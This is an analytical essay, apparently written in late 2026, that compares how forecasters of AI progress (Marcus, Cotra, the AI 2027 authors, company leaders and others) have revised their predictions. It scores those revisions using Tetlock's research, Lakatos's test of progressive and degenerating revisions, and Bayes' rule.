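Marcus has predicted financial trouble since August 2023, when he asked whether generative AI might turn out to be a dud. He argued that every company was using similar techniques on similar data, so OpenAI would lose its lead, prices would fall and profits would be hard to find. In November 2026 he wrote that this was happening, and much of it was. Prices have collapsed, and OpenAI now has strong competitors. "Dud" has turned out to be a poor forecast of revenue, but he is right that large profits have not appeared.

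Asianet Newsable's *Gary Marcus Warns OpenAI Could Become ‘WeWork Of AI’* summarises a CNBC interview in which Marcus pointed to OpenAI's repeated delays in going public. He compared it to WeWork, an office-rental company whose planned share sale collapsed in 2019 and which went bankrupt in 2023. If OpenAI had to sell itself at a discount, he said, Nvidia could suffer too. He thought the most vulnerable companies were "neoclouds", which rent out AI chips and depend heavily on outside funding, which he said was getting more expensive. He also cited a Bank of England study of about 10,000 decision-makers that found limited productivity gains so far.

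Others in the industry share part of his concern. Newcomer reports that in a poll at the Cerebral Valley AI Summit, an industry conference, 80% of respondents thought AI was in a bubble that would probably deflate the following year or later. Almost all respondents were also optimistic about Anthropic's coming share sale. These views are compatible, since an investor can expect most AI companies to fail and still want shares in one that succeeds.

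Some of Marcus's evidence is weaker than his general case. He wrote that nobody would be surprised if AI-written code had caused a large Microsoft outage, but this was speculation. A delayed share sale can have many explanations, especially when a company can still raise $122 billion privately.

### What a crash would show

A financial crash would show that investors had expected larger or earlier profits than they got, but would not by itself show that AI had hit a technical wall. The Nasdaq stock index fell by more than three quarters between 2000 and 2002, and many internet companies went bankrupt, yet internet use kept growing. AI models could likewise keep improving while competition drove prices down to cost and left shareholders with nothing.

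If investment in AI crashed, the order of events would help show whether the cause was technical or economic. If well-funded training runs had stopped producing better models before investors withdrew, the cause would be technical. If each run was still lowering loss by about as much as scaling laws predict, scaling would still be working, but the improvement would be worth less than it cost. Published loss curves make this easier to check now than in 2024, provided companies keep publishing them during a downturn.

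A crash would still slow progress. By Ord's figures, if computation stopped growing and algorithms kept improving at the same rate, halving the loss on Kaplan's curve would take 12.6 years instead of 5.6. It might take even longer, because researchers need computation to test new algorithms. But the chips would still exist. If neoclouds went bankrupt, their creditors would probably sell or rent them out cheaply, and the surviving developers could train models for less than their rivals had paid before the crash.

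## Forecasts of early transformative AI that were moved

Thompson and colleagues overestimated the cost of scaling because algorithms improved faster than they expected. Ajeya Cotra, who expected scaling to work, made a similar mistake in one of the most influential AI forecasts of the early 2020s, which made her date for transformative AI later than it would otherwise have been. Other people who expect fast progress have named dates that proved too early, and some have moved their dates both earlier and later.

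### Cotra's biological anchors

Cotra wrote her 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk. She defined transformative AI as software that makes economic growth ten times faster, so that the economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25, as she explained in AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021). Her method had four steps:

1. Estimate how much computation it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020. Nobody knew, so Cotra took several guesses from biology, which she called anchors, and combined them in a weighted average. Some started from the computing power of a human brain and varied how far ahead the system had to plan, from seconds to years. Another counted all the computation that animal brains had done over the course of evolution.
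2. Estimate how quickly better algorithms would reduce that requirement.
3. Estimate how much computation developers could afford each year, given falling prices and growing budgets.
4. Work out how likely it was, for each year, that developers could afford enough.

The report gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*.

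In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her median for transformative AI to about 2040 and gave it a 15% chance of arriving by 2030. She now set a lower bar for what would count as transformative, thought that training on short tasks might be enough, and had seen faster progress than she expected. She recalibrated her forecast within the same framework.

Scott Alexander checked Cotra's inputs against later data in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), using a comparison by John Crox that took the actual figures from Epoch AI. Cotra had expected effective computation, which is the amount of computation multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use it, to grow 3.6-fold a year, and it grew 10.7-fold. Her estimates of spending and chip prices were close, but she had expected algorithms to become 30% more efficient each year, and they became 200%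 more efficient each year.

The effect of such an error is easy to calculate. If a transformative system needs F times the effective computation available today, and the supply grows g-fold each year, the wait in years is

$$t = \frac{\log F}{\log g}$$

Alexander describes the gap in 2020 as about twelve orders of magnitude, so the table sets F to 10¹² and assumes constant growth.

| Assumption | Yearly growth (g) | Wait from 2020 |
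|---|---|---|
| Cotra's inputs | 3.6 | 22 years |
| Algorithmic progress corrected | 8.3 | 13 years |
| All inputs corrected | 10.7 | 12 years |

Cotra's own median was later than the first row implies because she expected spending to grow more slowly once it became very large. Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model, which also allowed for AI speeding up AI research, gave a date of 2030 when Crox put in the corrected numbers.

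Cotra had warned readers about the weak input, writing that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends." She took her figure mainly from a single paper, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 image classifier had halved every 16 months. She lengthened this to about two and a half years, reasoning that progress would probably be faster on a narrow, well-defined test than towards a transformative system. Later research instead found that efficiency improved much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones. Using the paper's own figure would not have corrected the forecast, since halving every 16 months is only a 68% improvement a year. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research had criticised her for entering such variables as single values instead of ranges, which made the model too confident. The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many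 forecasters now consider likely.

Alexander concludes that the method was sound but one wrong number threw off the result. The LessWrong post *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* replies that estimating the computation required for AGI was the hard part, and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. Neither side can prove its case yet, because nobody will know how much computation AGI takes until somebody builds it. The inputs have turned out to be wrong, but in 2026 it is too early to say the same of the median forecast of 2052.

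A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suspected that social pressure had shaped Cotra's result, and that she would have adjusted something else if a better figure for algorithms had produced a startling date. The commenter noted as evidence that she attributed her 2022 revision more to thinking and talking with people than to events. Alexander answered that she had relied on the only usable study at the time, so she had little choice. The commenter replied that her 2022 post listed about five other changes, all of which shortened the forecast, so she could have adjusted other parts of it. The suspicion is hard to test, and it applies equally to forecasters who move their dates when their friends do.

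### AI 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over programming at a leading company early in 2027 and the company has superintelligence by the end of the year. Co-author Scott Alexander announced it on Astral Codex Ten in *Introducing AI 2027*, which he subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated".

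The complication was partly statistical, because the scenario was set close to the mode, the year that most of its authors considered most likely. Their medians, the dates by which they gave AI a 50% chance of arriving, were later because it could be delayed by decades but could not arrive much sooner. Eli Lifland, for example, had a median of 2030 for an AI that programs better than the best people.

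The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model*, which replaced the group's earlier model in December 2025, put full automation of coding three to five years later, largely because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. Several newspapers reported a retreat from 2027, but as the group complained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, they had compared the old mode with the new medians, which overstated how much later the dates had moved.

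The group then moved the forecasts earlier three times in 2026. The first two revisions concern the "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

| Forecast made | Forecaster | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
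| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | November 2027 |
| August 2026 | Halstead | Automated coder | January 2029 |
| August 2026 | Lifland | Automated coder | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | All authors of the update | Superhuman AI researcher | During 2027 |

In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) gave four reasons for the April change. They had switched to METR's newer task-length data, added recently tested models, and shortened their estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5. Kokotajlo was also so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 that he lowered the task length he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. The first three reasons come from measurements, but the fourth is a judgement about what an automated coder must be able to do.

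In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two other methods. One was based on AI companies' revenue, and the other, which they preferred, on uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. If uplift is u now, the excess over 1 doubles every d months, and an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of U, the wait is

$$t = d\,\log_2\frac{U-1}{u-1}$$

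Kokotajlo's estimates were u = 2, d = 5 months and U = 20, which gives 21 months, or May 2028. The date depends heavily on the starting value, which nobody has measured well. Anthropic's staff put their own uplift at about 4, which would bring the date forward to September 2027. A METR experiment found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, although METR thought this was too low because people who found AI most useful were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.2 gives May 2029.

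Kokotajlo was somewhat more confident because all three methods gave him similar dates. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, since he chose the parameters for each method, and the group acknowledged that it might have been subconsciously biased towards its existing views. The August forecasts were also newly conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible. This condition separates the technology from politics, but it makes the forecasts harder to score, because companies did delay training in 2026.

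### How the scenario compared with events

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) have graded their own scenario, *AI 2027*, in more detail than most critics of scaling have graded their own predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, they estimated in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised this to about 75%. At 65%, the events the scenario placed in 2027 would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029.

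A critic writing for Second Thoughts objected that the 65% came mostly from benchmark scores and data-centre construction. The authors estimated that uplift, which matters most to the scenario's argument, was only 17% of what they had predicted. Revenue was at 80%, and one of the authors replied that it had since overtaken the scenario.

The August update put the pace at 70 to 90%. This figure isn't fully comparable with February's, because the group had dropped some older predictions about benchmarks and computing power. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* also lists clear misses. In the scenario, China merges its AI projects in mid-2026 and makes computing power a national priority, but there was no sign of this. The leading American company in the scenario was better protected against intruders than Anthropic or OpenAI were in reality. The authors thought their largest error was their forecast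 of public interest in AI, which had not grown at all in the survey they had chosen to measure it.

### The November 2026 revision

On 5 November METR published a report by four of its researchers, who had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. They estimated that the company was progressing about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI had caused roughly 80% of the acceleration.

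Five days later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development. The term means that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. The update also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. In August, even Kokotajlo had given only a 50% chance that the superhuman researcher would arrive before 2029.

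They called the METR report the biggest reason for the change. They calculated from it that AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI, which was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive model had given this less than a 4% chance. Either the model was badly overconfident or METR's estimate is too high.

Outsiders can't easily tell which. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as commercially sensitive, and METR depends on the company for access, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Cotra, who now works at METR, said that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year", but called for far more and better evidence.

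Others moved less. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and thought some people were overreacting. He also asked why anyone had needed METR to confirm what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year, as Mowshowitz recounts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

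Naam argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasters should be moving their dates later instead. He used data that OpenAI and Google had released on how their staff use AI. Real research tasks were messier than benchmark tasks, and the ones AI could handle were much shorter. The length of task that AI could complete inside OpenAI with 80% success also grew far more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* had projected.

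Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* helps explain why both sides can find support. Greenblatt found that AI could handle easy-to-check programming tasks about 20 times as long as those it could handle in METR's own set, though he had expected a factor of four. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, the tasks it could handle were only a third to a half as long as on METR's set. A forecaster's date therefore depends heavily on which kind of task limits the pace of AI research. Greenblatt did not think the gap on companies' internal tasks was growing quickly, which contradicts Naam.

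### Dates from the heads of AI companies

In his January 2025 essay *Reflections*, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI was "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it", but he gave no date. About fourteen months later, he told an audience he would bet that there was "another new architecture to find", as large an improvement as the transformer had been over earlier networks.

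Marcus, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, took this as a retreat, but the quoted remark doesn't go that far. Altman could think that a better design exists and also that present methods would reach AGI, and he did not say that AGI depended on finding the better design. He gave no date or test in either statement, so he could not have been shown to be wrong.

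In the same essay, Altman wrote that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" in 2025 and change what companies produce. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks this as missed, along with Elon Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code. By August 2026 it had settled five forecasts and counted only one as correct, that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The ledger is a selection of the loudest predictions, which are unlikely to be the most careful, and Altman had written only that agents "may" arrive.

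Anthropic also expected something close to AGI by early 2027. It called this "powerful AI", meaning a system that outperforms Nobel Prize winners in most fields and can work on its own for weeks. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt praised the company for making a prediction at all, tried to make it precise enough to score, and gave it a 6% chance. At Davos in January 2026, Amodei said that AI was six to 12 months from doing most software engineering from start to finish, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026).

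### Forecasters who expected slower progress

Groups with no stake in an AI company have mostly underestimated progress instead. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned the forecasts of MMLU scores that Chinchilla quickly exceeded. The same forecasters did worse on MATH, a set of competition problems on which the best model then scored 6.9%. They predicted 12.7% by June 2022 and about 52% by June 2025. Google's Minerva scored 50.3% in June 2022. The results on both tests fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges.

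This surprised some of the people who later became known for forecasting early AGI. Lifland, who would help write *AI 2027* three years later, wrote in *Personal forecasting retrospective* that the MATH result was one reason he had moved his median for AGI earlier, to 2050.

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for subject experts and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. The superforecasters' median date for an AI to win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad was 2035, and the experts' was 2030. It happened in July 2025, though the superforecasters had put the chance of it happening by 2025 at 2.3% and the experts at 8.6%.

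AI researchers have also predicted some advances too late. In a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, they expected AI to need until about 2027 to write simple Python programs, which ChatGPT could do by the end of 2022. Their median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2060. When AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2023, with 2,778 respondents, the median moved to 2047.

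The same survey shows how much forecasts depend on the definition of the milestone. Researchers gave a median of 2116 for when machines could fully automate every occupation, 69 years later than their median for every task. The two answers should be close, because occupations are made up of tasks. Comparing Cotra's 2040 with Kokotajlo's November 2027 makes even less sense, because Cotra's milestone requires explosive economic growth, while Kokotajlo's requires only that a company could do without human programmers. Cotra's milestone could come years after Kokotajlo's even if both forecasts were exactly right.

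In 2020, the median Metaculus forecast put the first general AI system roughly 50 years away. By early 2025 the median had moved to about 2031, and by the end of that year it was about 2033. Wiblin (2026) describes the same swing in opinion across the field. The first reasoning models made short forecasts popular in early 2025, but by the second half of the year forecasts were later than they had been before those models appeared. The length of tasks that models could complete, as measured by METR, kept growing at its usual rate throughout, so the swing probably had more to do with GPT-5's reception than with the measurements.

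Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of results. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated the pace of progress the most, and experts by less. Company leaders had mostly overestimated it slightly, as what they expected in six months took six to 18 months. Todd also included his own forecasts from March 2025, which were too slow.

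### The size of the errors

Most of these errors can be compared by dividing the time AI took to reach a milestone by the time the forecaster expected it to take. A value below 1 means AI reached it sooner than expected.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Actual time ÷ expected time |
|---|---|---|
| Caplan | An A on his exam (about an even chance by 2029) | Under 0.1 |
| Steinhardt's forecasters | About 50% on MATH | 0.2 |
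| Superforecasters | Olympiad gold medal | 0.2 |
| Experts in the same tournament | Olympiad gold medal | 0.4 |
| Cotra | A given rise in effective computation | 0.5 |
| Authors of *AI 2027* | Measures of progress in 2025 and 2026 | 1.1 to 1.5 |
| Company leaders, as scored by Todd | Various | 1 to 3 |

On this scale, people who expected slow progress made the larger errors, and Cotra, who believed in scaling, also underestimated the pace. But the table can include only events that have happened. Musk predicted superhuman AI by the end of 2025, and because it hasn't arrived, the ratio for his forecast is still growing. Most of Marcus's and LeCun's claims have no dates, so they can't be included.

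The forecasts that proved too slow were mostly about tests, which have clear answers that developers can train for, while those that proved too fast were mostly about work, such as agents joining companies or AI speeding up research. METR's November estimate is the main evidence that progress in AI's work is now catching up with the forecasts, but it comes from one company that has withheld much of the data.

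## How the forecasters revised: a comparison of the cases

The table covers nine forecasters or groups whose response to later events is known. The outcomes are those of late 2026.

| Forecaster | Claim | Date | Threshold | Outcome | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus | Deep learning is hitting a wall (2022) | None; end of 2027 for his bet | None; eight of ten tasks for his bet | Language models improved greatly; the bet is open | Kept the theory and said the essay was about AGI |
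| LeCun | Language models cannot reach human-level intelligence | None | None | Models answered his question about a pushed table; the wider claim is open | Repeated the claim |
| Caplan | AI will not soon do well on his exams (2023) | January 2029 | An A or A-minus on five of six | An A on both exams he graded in 2023; the bet is open | Gave up the forecast, kept his view that economic change will be slow |
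| Vitor | Image generators will keep muddling instructions (2022) | June 2025 | Three of five prompts | Five of five | Conceded the bet, kept his wider view |
| Hofstadter | Deep-learning translators process words without ideas (2018) | None | None | Later models did far more than he had thought possible | Partly abandoned his theory of thought |
| Chollet | Language models or scaling alone will probably not solve ARC (2024) | None | Mastering the puzzles | o3 scored up to 87.5% within the year | Narrowed the claim to pretraining and made harder tests |
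| Villalobos and colleagues | Training sets will use up high-quality text (2022) | About 2024 | 9 trillion words | A training set passed that size in 2024, and progress continued | Raised the estimate and moved the date to about 2028 |
| Cotra | Enough computation will produce transformative AI (2020) | Median of 2052 | Economic growth ten times faster | Open; effective computation grew faster than she expected | Moved the median to about 2040 |
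| Authors of *AI 2027* | AI will automate AI research (2025) | 2027 | AI takes over programming, then superintelligence | Open; progress has been somewhat slower than in the scenario | Moved their dates later, then earlier three times |

Caplan and Vitor each agreed with an opponent on how to judge the result, and both made concessions that anyone can check. Hofstadter had no deadline or opponent, yet he conceded more than either of them. A forecaster can evidently revise honestly without setting a threshold and a deadline, but outsiders can then hardly tell how large the revision should have been.

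### Tetlock's study of failed forecasts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected political and economic forecasts from experts for almost 20 years and published the results in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. He assessed 28,000 predictions, according to Scientific American's *Journalist Chris Mooney Is Wrong, Again, about “Experts”*. Collins explains in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment* that experts divided ten points among three possible outcomes, such as economic growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. Seven points on one outcome meant a 70% chance.

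Tetlock scored the experts on calibration (whether events they gave a 10% chance happened about 10% of the time) and on discrimination (whether they gave high probabilities to what happened and low ones to what didn't). They barely beat a rule that gave every outcome one chance in three, and they lost to a simple rule that predicted recent trends would continue. Bryan Caplan, the economist in the table, has argued that the test was harsh on the experts because the questions were hard and the fixed answers gave them no chance to show that they could reject absurd possibilities.

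Accuracy varied with experts' style of thinking but not with their years of experience. Tetlock used "hedgehogs" for experts who applied one big idea to everything and "foxes" for those who combined many smaller ideas. When a result surprised them, foxes changed their probabilities by about 59% of the amount that Bayes' rule required, and hedgehogs by 19%. In some exercises, hedgehogs revised their probabilities in the wrong direction.

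Tetlock also recorded how experts defended forecasts that had failed. Four of these defences are common in arguments about AI, among both optimists and sceptics.

An expert can claim to have been right but early. Marcus asked in 2023 whether generative AI would be a dud, and wrote in November 2026 that the financial trouble he had predicted was happening. *AI 2027* said that its 2027 events might come as late as mid-2029. This version of the defence is better because it gives a date that readers can check.

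The claim to have been nearly right is harder to test. In 2022 Alexander declared that he had won his bet with pictures that only came close to meeting its terms, though he later withdrew this. After Alexander did win, Marcus pointed out that the model still failed, as he had expected, on pictures slightly more complicated than those in the bet. Near misses deserve some credit, but Collins notes that Tetlock's experts claimed that credit for themselves and almost never gave it to people who had predicted the opposite.

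Some forecasts depend on conditions that forecasters can later say were not met. Marcus argues that in late 2023 companies stopped relying on larger models alone, so later progress doesn't count against his claims about deep learning alone. The *AI 2027* group can say that its August 2026 dates assumed development at full speed. Neither condition was added after the fact. Marcus had recommended hybrid systems in his original essay, but he never specified how much conventional code a system could contain before it stopped being deep learning alone.

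Finally, experts said they had made the right mistake, usually because it was better to err on the side of caution. Louis Menand, in a review that Scientific American quotes, mentions the related excuse of having been "wrong for the right reasons". Alexander defended Cotra's poor figure for algorithmic progress this way, saying she had relied on the only usable study at the time. Vitor admitted his bet was sloppy but thought it useful anyway. When Tetlock adjusted his scores to credit cautious errors, the hedgehogs still did worse than the foxes.

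Caplan could have used a defence of this kind but did not. His rule that 95% of new technologies disappoint allows one exception in 20, and he did not claim that AI was the exception.

A defence can be true, and forecasters are sometimes right but early. But forecasters can offer such defences whatever happens, particularly when the forecast was vague. *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) points out that "might happen" can mean a probability as low as 10% or as high as 90%.

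### The AI effect and Dreyfus on chess

A critic can also leave the forecast unchanged and decide that the task matters less. People often stop regarding an ability as a sign of intelligence once machines have it, a pattern known as the AI effect. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Hofstadter recorded the best-known statement of it, that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet.

Chess is the standard example. In the late 1950s the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world champion by 1967. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought such forecasts absurd. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), he traced them to early successes and to a belief that intelligent activities differ only in complexity. He distinguished four types of intelligent activity and argued that digital computers could handle only two. Progress on the other two, he wrote, would have to wait for an entirely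 different sort of computer, of which the human brain was the only existing prototype.

Hubert Dreyfus thought that good chess depended on an unconscious sense of which moves matter, which no program could capture by searching through combinations, and he said that no computer could yet play a decent game. In 1967 he lost to a program called Mac Hack in a match arranged by Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT. *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Papert, 1968) has a section headed "Computers Can't Play Chess", followed by one headed "Nor Can Dreyfus". Dreyfus protested that he had never said a computer would not play chess. He was right about his wording, but his argument had given readers good reason to expect that programs would stay weak.

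IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, McDermott (1997) admitted that he had been wrong a year earlier, when he told his AI students that this was many years away. He noted that many people were now rushing to say that the machine was not intelligent and that its victory had no bearing on AI's future. A commentary in the Washington Examiner argued that Deep Blue was not intelligent because it merely calculated, while real AI meant imitating human thought. In 2005, Dreyfus was still debating with the philosopher Daniel Dennett whether the victory showed that AI had succeeded.

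These critics had a point, because Deep Blue could only play chess, and its victory showed that chess doesn't require general intelligence. But this was a new finding, and it should have reduced confidence in any theory that strong chess needs human-like perception. The same reasoning applies to Vitor, who had said that producing his kind of picture correctly was as hard as general intelligence, and to Chollet, who decided after o3's success that the original ARC puzzles were simpler than people had realised. A critic may conclude that a task was easier than it looked, but should then have less confidence in the theory that implied it was hard.

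Dreyfus's wider theory held up better than his example. He was criticizing programs that follow explicit symbolic rules, and those programs did struggle with perception and common sense, where neural networks later succeeded. He was also right that Simon's deadline was too soon. Computers took about 40 years to do what Simon expected in ten, a larger relative error than in most of the recent forecasts that were too early.

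### Two tests for a revision

The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos offered one way to tell a sound revision from an excuse. He observed that scientists rarely give up a theory after one failed prediction. They keep its core and change one of the assumptions around it. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's laws predicted, astronomers kept the laws and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it. They calculated where the planet should be, and in 1846 an observer found Neptune close to that position. Lakatos called a series of revisions progressive if it leads to new predictions and some of them come true, and degenerating if it only explains away what has already happened.

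Bayes' rule gives another test, which depends on how much probability the theory had given to the result. Suppose a sceptic's theory and a rival theory start at even odds. The sceptic's theory gives a 10% chance that AI will reach some threshold by a certain date, and the rival gives 60%. If AI reaches it, the probability of the sceptic's theory falls to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.10}{0.5 \times 0.10 + 0.5 \times 0.60} = \frac{0.05}{0.35} \approx 14\%$$

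Suppose the sceptic says afterwards that the theory gave this outcome a 50% chance. Replacing 0.10 with 0.50 gives 45%, so a serious failure becomes a minor one. The table also shows the results if AI had missed the threshold, and if the figure was 90%.

| Chance the sceptic's theory gave to success | Theory's probability if AI succeeds | Theory's probability if AI fails |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14% | 69% |
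| 50% | 45% | 56% |
| 90% | 60% | 20% |

A sceptic who said only that AI "might" reach the threshold can choose any row after the event. This can happen without dishonesty, since many of Tetlock's experts remembered giving whatever happened a higher probability than they actually had. The effect of this misremembering is about as large as that of stubbornness. By Tetlock's averages, a hedgehog who remembered the 10% correctly would have moved only from 50% to 43%, and a fox to 29%.

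Someone at even odds between the theories expects AI to succeed 35% of the time. If they use the top row whether AI succeeds or fails, the theory's probability after the result averages exactly 50%, as it should, because nobody can know in advance that the evidence will favour their side. Switching to the middle row when AI succeeds is tempting, but it leaves the theory at 69% after a failure and 45% after a success, which averages 61%.

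### Two sceptical revisions

Marcus passes part of Lakatos's test. In his 2022 essay, he forecast that hybrids of neural networks and symbols would make progress, and Claude Code and machine-checked proofs are reasonable examples. He has also made new predictions that could fail, including that AI won't manage eight of his ten tasks by the end of 2027. But he explains what went wrong with the wall forecast by saying that the essay was about AGI, and this explanation yields no new predictions about language models.

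Marcus can't be scored using Bayes' rule, because "We may already be running into scaling limits" gives no probability. The years of improvement that followed could therefore leave his theory anywhere between the table's top and bottom rows. His bet also reveals little about his confidence, because its ten-to-one stakes would attract even someone who expected to lose.

Chollet's revised view was that larger pretraining runs would not produce general problem-solving, while systems that adapt as they work might. This view led to new tests, and his foundation, ARC Prize, correctly expected the models of the day to do badly on them. That success is limited evidence for his view because the designers had chosen the later puzzles to be hard for existing models. The foundation's predictions about what would happen next were less accurate. It expected that even an AI that solved the games of ARC-AGI-3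 would explore much more than people do, but GPT-6 Astra needed about half as many actions as people. This new prediction was false, so Lakatos would count it against the revision.

Under Bayes' rule, Chollet's forecast that a leading model would master those games in about a year should count only slightly against him, because "about a year" hardly rules out six months. ARC Prize's 2024 advertisement that the original puzzles were impossible for modern AI ruled out much more, so o3's score in December of that year should have counted correspondingly more against it.

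### Two optimistic revisions

Cotra's 2022 revision moved her median about 12 years earlier. Some of her reasons, such as a lower bar for what counts as transformative, led to no predictions that anyone could soon check. The later correction of her figures for algorithmic progress does better on Lakatos's test because it makes the theory easier to prove wrong. With the corrected growth rates, her method points to the early 2030s. If computation and algorithms keep improving at that pace and nothing transformative happens by then, the method will have failed decades before the original version could have.

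The lack of transformative AI so far barely lowers the probability that her theory is right. She gave transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2031. If about half of that probability fell before the end of 2026, then under her theory there was a 95% chance that it would not arrive by then. Under a rival theory that it will never arrive, this was certain. If the two theories started out equally likely, Bayes' rule lowers the probability of hers only to 49%. It is therefore too early to call her forecast a failure or a success.

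The *AI 2027* group took a bigger risk by making a new prediction. In December 2025 it moved its forecasts to later dates because it expected AI to speed up research less than it had previously thought. METR's report on Anthropic in November 2026 implied a speedup to which the group had assigned less than a 4% chance, even in its most aggressive model. If the report is right, the new prediction was wrong, but the underlying idea that AI would accelerate AI research was supported.

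Suppose a rival model with stronger feedback had given that speedup a 40% chance. If the two models had seemed equally likely beforehand, the probability that the group's model was right would fall to 9%. But the measurement is also uncertain. If METR's method had a one in five chance of producing such a figure even when the true speedup was smaller, that probability would fall only to 31%. The group was right to revise, but how much it should have revised depends heavily on evidence that Anthropic redacted.

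Tetlock's work suggests another hazard in its method. He asked experts how likely Canada was to break up, and their probabilities for the possible answers added up to 100%, as they should. When he split the question into detailed stories about elections, referendums and the economy, the probabilities added up to 158% on average, and to 209% for the foxes. A vivid story makes each step easier to imagine. The group partly guarded against this by publishing separate medians.

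### When moving the date is right

A forecast that gets the date wrong may still have the mechanism right, because the date usually depends on several other estimates. Villalobos and colleagues kept their mechanism, in which training sets outgrow the supply of human text, and replaced only their estimate of the supply. Training sets did grow faster than the supply, so the forecasters were right to keep the mechanism and drop the 2024 date. The new forecast can also be proved wrong, because its range of dates ends in 2032.

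Simon's chess forecast is a more extreme case. A computer did beat the world champion, but three decades later than he predicted. Someone who concluded in 1967 that machines would never do it would have been more wrong than he was.

A forecaster who postpones a prediction should still become less confident in the mechanism behind it after each missed deadline. Suppose a mechanism has a 50% chance of being real. If it is real, there is a 30% chance that it produces the predicted result by the deadline, and if it isn't, the result never comes. A missed deadline then lowers the probability that the mechanism is real from 50% to 41%. If the forecaster sets a new deadline that a real mechanism would have a 50% chance of meeting, and misses that as well, the probability falls to 26%.

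Sceptics can miss a deadline only if they say when progress should stop or when their preferred alternative should succeed. LeCun came close to setting one in April 2026, when he estimated that it would take five years to convince people that AI was on a good path. But he offered five years as the best case, so he won't have missed a deadline if 2031 passes and nobody is convinced.
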